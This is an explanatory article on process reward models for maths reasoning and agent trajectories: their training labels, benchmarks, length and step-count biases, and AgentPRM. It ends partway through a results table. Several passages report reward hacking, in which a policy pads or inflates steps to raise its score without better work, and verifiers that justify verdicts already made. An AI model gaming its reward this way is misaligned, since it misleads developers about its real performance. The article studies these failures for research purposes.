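# Process reward models for reasoning and agent trajectories, and their length and step biases

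## What a process reward model is and what length bias means

A process reward model (PRM) scores each intermediate step of another AI system's work. That work may be a written solution to a mathematics problem or a series of actions, such as searching an online shop and buying an item. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole response or to its final answer. Developers use both kinds of score to choose among candidate solutions and to train language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A PRM has a length bias when its scores change with the number of words or steps even though the work is equally correct.

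A word problem shows how the two kinds of model differ. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, drops 3 rolls, packs the rest in bags of 5 and sells every bag for 2 dollars. How much money does the baker take in? Suppose a language model writes the four lines below. The last column contains made-up scores like those a good PRM would give.

| Step | Text | Correct? | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
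| 1 | 6 trays of 8 rolls make 48 rolls. | Yes | 0.98 |
| 2 | 48 − 3 = 45 rolls are left. | Yes | 0.97 |
| 3 | 45 ÷ 5 = 8 bags. | No, 9 bags | 0.05 |
| 4 | 8 × 2 = 18 dollars. | No, 8 × 2 = 16 | 0.04 |

The right answer is 18 dollars, and the solution reaches it because the error in the multiplication cancels the error in the division. The language model that wrote the lines is called the policy. Each line is a step, the unit that receives one score, and the four lines together are the trajectory. For an agent, an AI system that acts in a software environment, a step is usually one action, and the trajectory also includes what the environment returns, such as the text of a web page.

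Anyone who checks only the final answer will mark this solution correct. An ORM usually learns from such marks, so its target here is a high score. A PRM's target is high for steps 1 and 2 and low for step 3. Its target for step 4 depends on the labelling convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) labelled every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so step 4 would count as wrong even if its arithmetic were sound. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its PRM only on the steps up to and including the first error, which leaves step 4 without a target.

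Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) formalize the distinction in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. For a problem $p$ and steps $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, an ORM computes one score, $r = R(p, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n)$. A PRM scores each step, $r_i = R(p, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_i)$. Each step's score therefore also depends on all the text before it, so rewording step 1 can change the score of step 3. Some PRMs output only the number. A generative PRM writes its judgement of the step as text, often after reasoning about it, and the score comes from that text.

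Language models reach right answers through bad reasoning often enough to matter. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies by two because "there are 2 days in a day" and still gets the total right. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 solutions from three small language models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. Uesato and colleagues' human annotators found it behind only 11% to 20% of their own models' correct answers when no reward model helped choose the solution. The 2026 paper counts every solution below a cut-off on a reasoning scale, while the annotators looked for major mistakes, so the different criteria may explain much of the gap. Right answers without sound reasoning can come from memorisation as well as from errors that cancel out. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical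 Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes models that could often produce the right answer with no written reasoning, and it cites memorised answers as a significant cause.

### Three uses of the scores

In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N solutions to the same problem, and the one with the highest score becomes the answer. A PRM therefore needs an aggregation rule to turn its step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. An ORM that had learned its labels perfectly would give the baker solution the same score as a flawless one, while a PRM would rank it lower because of the low score at step 3.

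A PRM can also guide a search while the solution is still incomplete. The policy proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from the highest-scoring one. In the baker problem, the search could replace the candidate with 8 bags with one that has 9 before step 4 is written. Uesato and colleagues used such a search to produce training examples, with 96 candidates for each step and at most 15 steps. At test time, however, letting a reward model choose after every step raised the rate of wrong final answers by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with letting it choose among complete solutions.

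The last use is as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a cycle in which the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the policy's weights. Over many repetitions, high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

The reward is often verifiable, set by a rule such as whether the final answer matches the known answer. This gives one number for a trajectory of perhaps dozens of steps and doesn't show which step led to it. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from. A PRM can supply the missing feedback on each step. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Liu (2026) asked a general-purpose model one yes/no question about each step and added the answers to the training signal. This raised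 a small policy's success by more than twenty points over a standard outcome-only method on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than ten on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

A flawed score can do more damage in training than in selection. In best-of-N, a bias can only promote a solution that the policy has already written, but training moves the policy towards whatever raises the score, including padding. Raising the reward without doing the task better is called reward hacking. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that PRMs are often better than ORMs for selection and search, but that the advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and PRMs may suffer severe hacking. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), process rewards give denser feedback than outcome rewards but are harder to collect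 and, if badly specified, easier to hack.

### Where process supervision came from

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a language task and found little difference between them. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 model-written solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The researchers then used each reward model to choose among 96 solutions per problem from the same policy. The final answer was wrong in 14.1% of cases with the PRM and 14.8% with the ORM. Among the right answers, 3.5% had a faulty step with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

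One reason for the near-draw is that Uesato and colleagues' ORM had partly turned into a PRM. It made a prediction after every step, and those predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. This complicates the baker example, because a real ORM might well give that solution a poor score. The researchers suspected that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. They warned against generalising, since wrong reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in grade-school mathematics.

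Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder mathematics problems, from the MATH dataset, and far more labels. They paid people to label steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM, built on GPT-4, chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems when given 1,860 candidates for each, and its lead over the ORM widened as the number of candidates grew. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a simple vote among the answers.

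The two large reward models were trained on different data, so their results are hard to compare. A cleaner test trained small models on identical solutions, with the large PRM replacing the human labellers. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. Part of the ORM's disadvantage came from solutions like the baker's: it improved noticeably when the large PRM, rather than a check of the final answer, labelled solutions as correct or incorrect. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists applications beyond mathematics, in code, images, robotics and agents.

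### From one length to four

Concern about length began with ORMs used to train chat assistants. These ORMs learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to get high scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their length and found that longer responses tended to score higher. The correlations were modest, ranging from about 0.18 to 0.39 across three reward models. After training, one assistant's average response had grown by a third, while the other two had grown by 7% and 2%. The assistant whose responses grew most had the reward model with the weakest correlation, so the correlation was a poor guide to how much training would lengthen responses. *A Long Way to Go*, published the same month, concluded that training on human preferences relied to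 a surprising extent on making responses longer. More recently, *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model favours verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

A chat response has one length, but "length" can mean four things with a PRM. An experiment on one of them may reveal little about the others.

In the most literal sense, length is the number of words in a step. Step 2 of the baker solution could read "Since the baker dropped 3 of the 48 rolls, we take 3 away from 48, and this leaves a total of 45 rolls." This version is about four times as long but does the same arithmetic. If the longer wording alone changes the step's score, the PRM has a step-length bias. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines length bias in PRMs this way.

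The number of steps can change without any change in the reasoning. A writer could split step 1 into two lines, or add a line after step 2 that repeats how many rolls are left. Step-count bias is a change in the total score that comes only from the number of steps. Step inflation is adding or splitting steps in a way that adds no reasoning but can raise the score. The bias can also work against solutions with more steps. Lightman and colleagues noted that multiplying step scores slightly disfavours them.

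An effect of a step's position in the sequence is easily mistaken for an effect of length, because only a long solution has a twentieth step. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately, by inserting redundant steps in one trial and reordering steps, where the logic allowed it, in another. The PRM Math-Shepherd was most sensitive to order, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was most sensitive to added steps.

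Total length is the size of the whole trajectory. It increases with both the length and the number of steps, so a correlation between score and total length doesn't distinguish step-length bias from step-count bias. Total length is even harder to interpret for agents because it includes text they read. An agent that opens a very long web page has a long trajectory even if it wrote little.

In ordinary solutions, these quantities are correlated. *LUCID* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini, as a step rater, judged long steps too harshly. But long steps also tended to be calculations and to come late in the solution, where its ratings were harsher anyway.

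### When a correlation is a bias

A PRM that gives higher scores to longer steps may be right to do so. If the baker solution had jumped from step 2 straight to "So 18 dollars", that short step would have skipped the division and deserved a low score. Zheng and colleagues also say in *CoLD* that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning.

Suppose 60% of the very short steps in a collection are correct and 80% of the longer ones are. A perfect PRM, which gives 1 to every correct step and 0 to every wrong one, will average 0.6 on the short steps and 0.8 on the longer ones. Its scores correlate with length even though it has no length bias. Conversely, if the longest steps contain the hardest calculations and are therefore wrong more often, a PRM that gives them an undeserved bonus might show no correlation with length.

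*CoLD* describes length bias with a causal graph. The content of a step determines both its length and its correctness, and an ideal score depends on correctness alone. The bias is any effect that length itself has on the score. Measuring it requires changing a step's length while keeping its meaning and correctness the same.

Even then, whether a penalty for padding is a bias depends partly on what the PRM is meant to measure. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a correct and reasonable step positive if it moved the solution forward and neutral if it did not, so a line that repeats "45 rolls are left" is neutral. Their final scoring counted neutral steps as positive, so a PRM that gave the repetition a low score would be making a mistake. They also tried counting neutral steps as negative, with almost the same accuracy, and under that rule the low score would be correct.

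A reward model can take length into account and still be unbiased. *One Bias After Another*, which deals with scores for whole answers, sets the narrower target that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. Discouraging length everywhere can increase errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections weakened the link between reward and length but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer response.

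## How a model learns to score a reasoning step

Most PRMs start out as ordinary language models. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, called a logit, which is higher for tokens more likely to come next. A PRM needs only two logits, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". It takes in the problem and all the steps up to and including step $i$, and it computes the logits $z_i^+$ (correct) and $z_i^-$ (incorrect). A function called the softmax then turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

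$$r_i = \frac{e^{z_i^+}}{e^{z_i^+} + e^{z_i^-}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_i^+ - z_i^-)}}$$

Suppose the logits for step 3 of the baker solution, "45 ÷ 5 = 8 bags", are −1.2 for "correct" and 1.7 for "incorrect". Then $e^{-1.2}$ is 0.30, $e^{1.7}$ is 5.47, and the score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 5.47), or 0.05.

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so a length bias that adds a fixed amount to this difference changes the score much more when the PRM is unsure than when it is confident. If longer wording adds 1 to the difference, whatever the step contains, a step that scored 0.50 rises to 0.73, but a step that scored 0.98 rises only to 0.99.

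Developers read the two logits in different ways. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) uses the probability of a "+" token after each step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that has two outputs, and read it at the line break after each step. A language model processes text from left to right, so one pass over the solution gives a score for every step.

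Training needs a label $y_i$ for each step, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one step is

$$-\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right].$$

Step 3 of the baker solution has the label 0, so a score of 0.05 gives a loss of only 0.05, while a score of 0.90 gives a loss of 2.30. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that this loss treats each step separately and imposes no relation between one score and the next. The loss also has no term for length. If the longer steps in the training data are more often correct, the model can lower its loss by using length as a cue.

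### ProcessBench, the usual test

ProcessBench tests whether a model can name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Twelve open models wrote its 3,400 solutions, to problems ranging from the grade-school GSM8K to the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH. For the baker solution, the right answer is step 3, and step 4 would be marked wrong. To get an answer from a PRM's scores, researchers pick a threshold, often 0.5, and take the first step that scores below it.

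The benchmark's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, $2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy on solutions that contain an error and $b$ is the accuracy on error-free solutions. A PRM that passes every solution gets 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, so its F1 is 0. With accuracies of 50% and 90%, F1 is 64.3%.

ProcessBench has a drawback for studying the effects of length. The twelve models split their solutions very unevenly, some into fragments and some into long paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redraw the step boundaries before annotation to make each step a logically complete unit. This made the labels more consistent, but it also removed much of the variation that would expose a PRM whose scores depend on how a solution is split. Solutions with errors still have slightly more steps than those without (8.6 against 7.4 on average in Omni-MATH),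 so a PRM that gave long solutions lower scores might even do slightly better on the benchmark.

### Where the labels come from

The most direct source of step labels is a human annotator, who reads the solution and looks for the first significant error. *AutoPRM* (2024) defines this error as a step whose reasoning is wrong, or one that makes the right answer unreachable unless it is revised. PRM800K's labels cover solutions to 12,000 problems. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), annotators labelled randomly chosen solutions for only the first 5% of the data. For the rest, the current PRM ranked several candidates, and the annotators received the wrong solutions that it ranked highest.

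Even experts find this work hard. Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with doctoral-level mathematics check each solution, adding up to two more if the first three disagreed. The first three agreed on 96% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but on only 48% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of all solutions on which no three annotators agreed. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a smaller benchmark with harder problems, took more than 500 hours of human labour.

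Monte Carlo labels replace the annotator with repeated attempts to finish the solution. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that a step counts as reliable if continuations from it often lead to the right answer. Suppose a model completes the baker solution 8 times from the end of step 2, where 45 rolls are left, and 7 completions reach the correct answer of 18 dollars. Step 2 gets the label 7/8, or 0.875. The model then completes the solution 8 times from the end of step 3, which wrongly gives 8 bags. Six completions end with a wrong amount. The other two reach 18 dollars, one by correcting the mistake and one by repeating the faulty multiplication 8 × 2 = 18, so step 3 gets 2/8, or 0.25.

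A developer can train on the fraction itself or turn it into a yes-or-no label. If one success is enough for a "yes", the wrong division in step 3 counts as correct. Eight completions also give a noisy estimate. When the true chance of success is 0.25, the standard error is about 0.15, and about one batch in ten will contain no success at all. Even a short solution of 4 steps needs 32 completions, 8 for each step. Liu and colleagues describe OmegaPRM, a method that reduces this work by using binary search to find the first error. It tests a point in the middle of a wrong solution, then the middle of the half that must contain the first error, and so on. In a solution of 16 steps, this can take four tests instead of sixteen.

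Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to Monte Carlo labels. The labels depend on the model that writes the completions, so a stronger model may be able to build on a step that a weaker one can't. A right answer is also weak evidence of sound reasoning on hard problems. Their annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and in 51.8% of such solutions for Omni-MATH. Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, while a PRM that the researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) derives labels from the statistical dependence between a step and the known answer, and these did better on ProcessBench than Monte Carlo labels.

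The third source is the judgement of another model. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) tested whether such a judge could work without the true answers. One model wrote 8 solutions to each of 8,000 problems. The judge then checked every solution 16 separate times, marking each step as correct or incorrect. The majority decided each step's label, so if 13 of the 16 checks rejected the baker's division, step 3 was labelled incorrect. For the training example, the researchers randomly picked one of the written checks that matched the majority on every step.

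The PRM trained on these examples reached an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on single checks reached 63.9, and one whose judge had seen the true answers reached 66.4. The lead over the latter is small, but it holds on all four parts of the benchmark. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to anchoring, in which a judge that knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. Anchoring would mislead a judge in cases like the baker solution. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

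Voting removes only the mistakes that vary from one check to the next. *LUCID*'s rater, for example, was too harsh on long steps. If a judge is too harsh on a long step in most of its 16 checks, the majority label will be too harsh as well, and the PRM will learn that bias.

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter check. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. They labelled the first step that failed the check, and every step after it, "incorrect". A second model separated out the failures caused only by the Lean version. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotation, but some labels are doubtful. In an audit of 60 steps marked as mathematical errors, another model judged 26 sound.

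A model's performance also depends on the standard of correctness used to label its training data. A small model trained on the LeanPRM labels beat the same model trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks but lost on ProcessBench, 74.9 to 83.0. This may be partly because a missing justification always counts as an error in LeanPRM, but counts in ProcessBench only if the gap affects the solution's validity.

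Other researchers derive step labels from inside the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, treat a step as more reliable when the router strongly favours the parts it selects and when this preference varies little within the step. They used each PRM to find the weakest step of a solution, and the policy then restarted from that step. A PRM trained on the router-based labels beat or tied the alternatives, including one trained on Monte Carlo labels, in all 30 combinations of model and task. However, the labels are only relative because the router's statistics are rescaled within each solution, so even a flawless solution has steps at the bottom of the scale. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and reports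 F1 scores 8 to 14 points above those of a language model prompted as a judge.

### Correctness, success and progress

These labels measure different things. Human annotators and judges mark whether a step is correct. Monte Carlo labels estimate the chance of success, $V_i$, the probability that a solution continued from step $i$ ends with the right answer. A third target is progress, the change in that chance, $V_i - V_{i-1}$. The table applies all three to steps that might appear in the baker solution, with made-up chances of success.

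| Possible step | Chance before | Correct? | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48 − 3 = 45 rolls are left." | 6/8 | Yes | 7/8 | +1/8 |
| "So the baker still has 45 rolls." (a repetition) | 7/8 | Yes | 7/8 | 0 |
| "Let b be the number of bags and m the money, so m = 2b." | 7/8 | Yes | 5/8 | −2/8 |
| "45 ÷ 5 = 8 bags." | 7/8 | No | 2/8 | −5/8 |
| "Check: 8 × 5 = 40, so it must be 9 bags." (after the error) | 2/8 | Depends on the convention | 8/8 | +6/8 |

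The repeated line gets a full score for correctness, a high score for success and zero for progress. A score near 0 is therefore right for a PRM that measures progress but wrong for one that measures correctness.

The algebra in the third row is correct, but in this example it makes the policy less likely to reach the right answer. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a logically correct step doesn't necessarily have a higher chance of leading to the right answer. A PRM that estimated this chance perfectly could therefore lose points on ProcessBench, which tests only correctness.

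Some PRMs combine the targets. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a widely used PRM, was trained on labels filtered to keep cases where Monte Carlo estimates agreed with a judge's verdicts. BiRM and DuaShepherd have separate outputs for a step's correctness and its chance of leading to the right answer. StepWiser, which writes out its judgements, learns from the relative change in the success rate, a form of progress.

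The last row of the table shows a gap in the usual human labels. They either mark everything after the first error as incorrect or stop there, so they can't teach a PRM to recognise a repair. Gan and colleagues designed a PRM that can. It estimates the probability $p_i$ that the solution contains no unresolved error after step $i$. For each step it also predicts a "break" probability $\alpha_i$, that the step spoils a valid solution, and a "repair" probability $\beta_i$, that it mends a spoiled one:

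$$p_i = p_{i-1}(1-\alpha_i) + (1-p_{i-1})\,\beta_i$$

Suppose $p_2$ is 0.97 and the wrong division has a break probability of 0.95 and a repair probability of 0.05. Then $p_3$ falls to 0.05. If the next step is the check in the last row, with a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of 0.90, $p_4$ recovers to 0.90. Current models often go back and correct their mistakes, which makes their solutions longer. A PRM that has learned to reject everything after an error will penalize these extra steps even when they correct the solution.

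### Step scores from outcome labels

Final answers are much cheaper to check than steps, so researchers have looked for ways to get step scores from a model that learns only from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues' ORM had drifted in this direction by accident. An implicit PRM does it by design, using two copies of a language model: a reference copy, which stays fixed, and a trained copy. Given the problem and the earlier steps, the reference copy assigns step $i$ the probability $q_i^{\text{ref}}$, and the trained copy assigns it $q_i^{\text{new}}$. As Liu and colleagues explain, the step's reward is the scaled difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

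$$r_i = \beta\,\left(\log q_i^{\text{new}} - \log q_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant, unrelated to the repair probability above. A step gets a positive reward if training has made it more likely. The step rewards add up to the reward of the whole solution. Training raises that total for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, so individual steps don't need labels.

This reward depends on length by construction, unlike the softmax score. The log-probability of a step is a sum over its tokens, so the reward is too. Suppose training has made every token 5% more likely and $\beta$ is 1. An 8-token step then gets a reward of 8 × log 1.05, or 0.39, and a 32-token version of the same step gets 1.56. In practice, the change varies by token, and filler may become no more likely or even less likely, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether a trained model favors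 longer or shorter steps.

An ordinary reward model trained on outcomes can also score steps. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) runs such a model on the unfinished solution at the end of each step, and measures the step's progress by subtracting the previous score from the current one.

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that a common training algorithm can produce step rewards without a PRM. GRPO samples a group of solutions to one problem and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If three solutions open with the same step and two of them end correctly, the shared step in effect receives a reward of 2/3, the mean of their outcomes, which is a Monte Carlo label from three completions. Sullivan and Koller prove the equivalence under mild assumptions about how the algorithm runs, and find that solutions in a group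 often share their openings.

Outcome labels alone still seem to be a weak way to learn where errors are. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, a PRM that used the final outcome as the target for every step scored 37.6 on ProcessBench, while one trained on a fifth of PRM800K's step labels scored 56.6. Their own model, trained on the same step labels plus a larger set of outcome labels, scored 65.8.

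### Generative PRMs and the best results of 2026

A generative PRM may be a general language model with a suitable prompt or a model trained for the task. It usually goes through the solution step by step, explains what it has checked, and ends each part with a verdict. The score can be the verdict itself or, in some models that Liu and colleagues describe, the probability of "Yes" rather than "No" at the end of the explanation. In the second case, the softmax works as before, but the text it is based on includes the model's own reasoning. GenPRM also runs code to check calculations. Generating all this text makes generative PRMs slower and increases the compute they need.

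Whether written reasoning helps seems to depend on the base model. Rahman and colleagues trained two versions of their PRM, one that gave only a verdict on each step and one that explained its verdict first. The version without explanations did slightly better on ProcessBench, scoring 67.5 against 65.7. Their base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, was not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to think at length before it answers. The newer Qwen3-4B can reason this way, and it scored much higher when it did. Gan and colleagues trained it on PRM800K labels to output scores directly, and it reached the 56.6 mentioned above. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it on PRM800K to reason first, and it reached 83.0. Before this training, it scored 74.3 with a prompt alone. The two teams used different training methods, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

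The explanation is also not always the real basis for the verdict. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-8B's mistakes and found that the model often seemed to justify a decision it had already made. One solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The model repeated the result without recalculating it and marked the step correct.

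Zhou and colleagues traced the decision to the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before it discusses a step. They measured the average difference in this state between correct rejections and wrong acceptances, then added that difference to the state while the model was running. The model then worked out x + 59 and reported the error. When applied everywhere, the adjustment caught more errors but also rejected more flawless solutions. For length bias, the finding means that an explanation that discusses only the mathematics does not prove that the step's length had no influence.

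General models with a good prompt now match or beat most specialised PRMs on ProcessBench. The table shows how the scores have changed. All the models in it except Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM write their judgements as text.

| Model | How it judges | F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Trained on Monte Carlo labels | 31.5 | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt only | 61.9 | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 |
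| o1-mini | Prompt only | 87.9 | Zheng and colleagues, 2024 |
| ScalePRM | Trained on majority votes of a judge | 67.5 | Rahman and colleagues, 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Trained on consensus labels | 70.5 | Gan and colleagues, 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt only | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, 2026 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt only | 84.5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, 2026 |
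| Claude Fable 5.1 | Prompt only | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Prompt only | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, 2026 |

The top scores of 2026 are thus close to 85, slightly below that of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, two years earlier. The prompts were different, so this is weak evidence of a decline. It may mean that ProcessBench no longer distinguishes between the best models. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of its labels may be wrong, and a model that applies a stricter standard for what needs justifying will lose points.

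The specialised models fall behind again on harder problems. Hard2Verify uses problems from recent international competitions, and its solutions are substantially longer than those in ProcessBench. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the strongest PRMs in the original Hard2Verify evaluation scored only 0.35 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy on wrong steps with accuracy on correct ones. The small model trained on PRM800K was within two points of Claude Sonnet 5 on ProcessBench, but trailed it by 20 points on Hard2Verify when judging whole solutions (63.1% against 83.1%). Because Hard2Verify's problems are also harder, the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

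## How the steps of an agent are scored

A line in a mathematical solution adds only text, while an agent's action also changes its environment, and the agent reads the result before it acts again. Suppose a shopping agent gets the instruction "Buy a blue one-litre steel bottle for under 20 dollars" and finishes in five actions.

| Action | What the agent reads first | What it does |
|---|---|---|
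| 1 | An empty search page | Searches for "blue steel bottle" |
| 2 | A list of bottles, without their sizes | Opens the first bottle |
| 3 | The page of a half-litre bottle | Goes back |
| 4 | The same list | Opens the second bottle |
| 5 | The page of a blue one-litre bottle at 18 dollars | Buys it |

Let $u$ be the instruction, $o_t$ the observation that the environment returns before action $t$, and $a_t$ the action itself. The trajectory is then

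$$\tau = (u, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

and the state $s_t$ is everything in it up to and including $o_t$. At the end the environment gives an outcome reward $r$ between 0 and 1, which is 1 here because the bottle fits the instruction.

Labels such as "correct" and "incorrect" don't fit these actions well. Opening the first bottle led nowhere, but the list showed no sizes, so the agent had to open one to check, and it could undo the choice with one click. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent trying to post a comment may first have to leave the page and log in, even though this takes it away from its target.

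Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) mentions sending an email and deleting a file. The environment's replies can also be random, as when an agent asks a customer a question. Both problems make Monte Carlo labels harder to collect, because they require many attempts from the same point.

### Expected success and progress

AgentPRM's basic target is the one that Monte Carlo labels estimate, the expected outcome when the policy continues from a given step:

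$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(u,\tau) \mid s_t, a_t\,\right],$$

known in reinforcement learning as the action value. Xi and colleagues call it "promise". The state value $V(s_t)$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions that the policy might choose in $s_t$, so it is the expected outcome before the agent has made its choice. The difference $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage, is their measure of "progress".

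In their tasks, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the agent gets no reward before the end. The value of a new state therefore equals the value of the action that led to it, $V(s_t) = Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, and progress is again the change in expected success from one step to the next. The table shows this calculation for the bottle, with invented values.

| Action | $V$ (before) | $Q$ (after) | Progress |
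|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 2. Open the first bottle | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 3. Go back | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 4. Open the second bottle | 0.55 | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| 5. Buy | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Going back (0.55) looks worse than the opening search (0.60) when judged by promise alone, but it is the better action when judged by progress. The detour as a whole still lowers promise by 0.05, because the example assumes that the shop allows only six actions and the agent has used two of them on the wrong bottle.

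To train the PRM, Xi and colleagues compare its score for each action, $M_t$, with a label $\hat{Q}_t$. The loss for one action is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat{Q}_t\right)^2 + \left[\,(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\,\right]^2.$$

The first term is the error in promise and the second is the error in progress. The second term is weighted by a factor, which was 1 in the experiments. Suppose the labels for the first two actions are 0.60 and 0.35, as in the table. A PRM that scores them 0.70 and 0.45 is too high by 0.10 both times but gets the drop of 0.25 right, so its loss on the second action is 0.005. Another PRM scores them 0.50 and 0.45. Each score is still off by 0.10, but the predicted drop is only 0.05, so its loss on the second action is 0.045.

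A PRM that predicted $Q$ perfectly would have zero loss on both terms, so the second term only affects which errors an imperfect PRM learns to avoid. After training, AgentPRM outputs only promise.

The labels come from complete trajectories, 16 for each task, without any restarts. For every action except the last, the label starts from the PRM's previous score and adds the surprises that followed:

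$$\hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}.$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the final action, whose label is the outcome reward. The constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of later temporal-difference errors. Combining temporal-difference learning with generalised advantage estimation is standard in reinforcement learning.

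Trajectory length affects the labels through $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. Xi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.95. If $\gamma$ is 1, the outcome's weight in the first action's label is $0.95^4$, or 0.81, in a 5-action trajectory, but only $0.95^{19}$, or 0.38, in a 20-action one. Early labels in long trajectories therefore depend more on the PRM's own later estimates. A $\gamma$ below 1 would also reduce the value of later successes, so the scores would favour shorter routes.

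Xi and colleagues tested the PRM on WebShop, BabyAI (a grid world with keys, doors and boxes) and TextCraft (crafting items by Minecraft recipes), and also on the GSM8K word problems. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter policy and a search that kept 8 partial trajectories and tried 8 next actions for each. The "value model" is a PRM trained to predict the trajectory's final reward after every action, without the progress term.

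| Task | ORM | Value model | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
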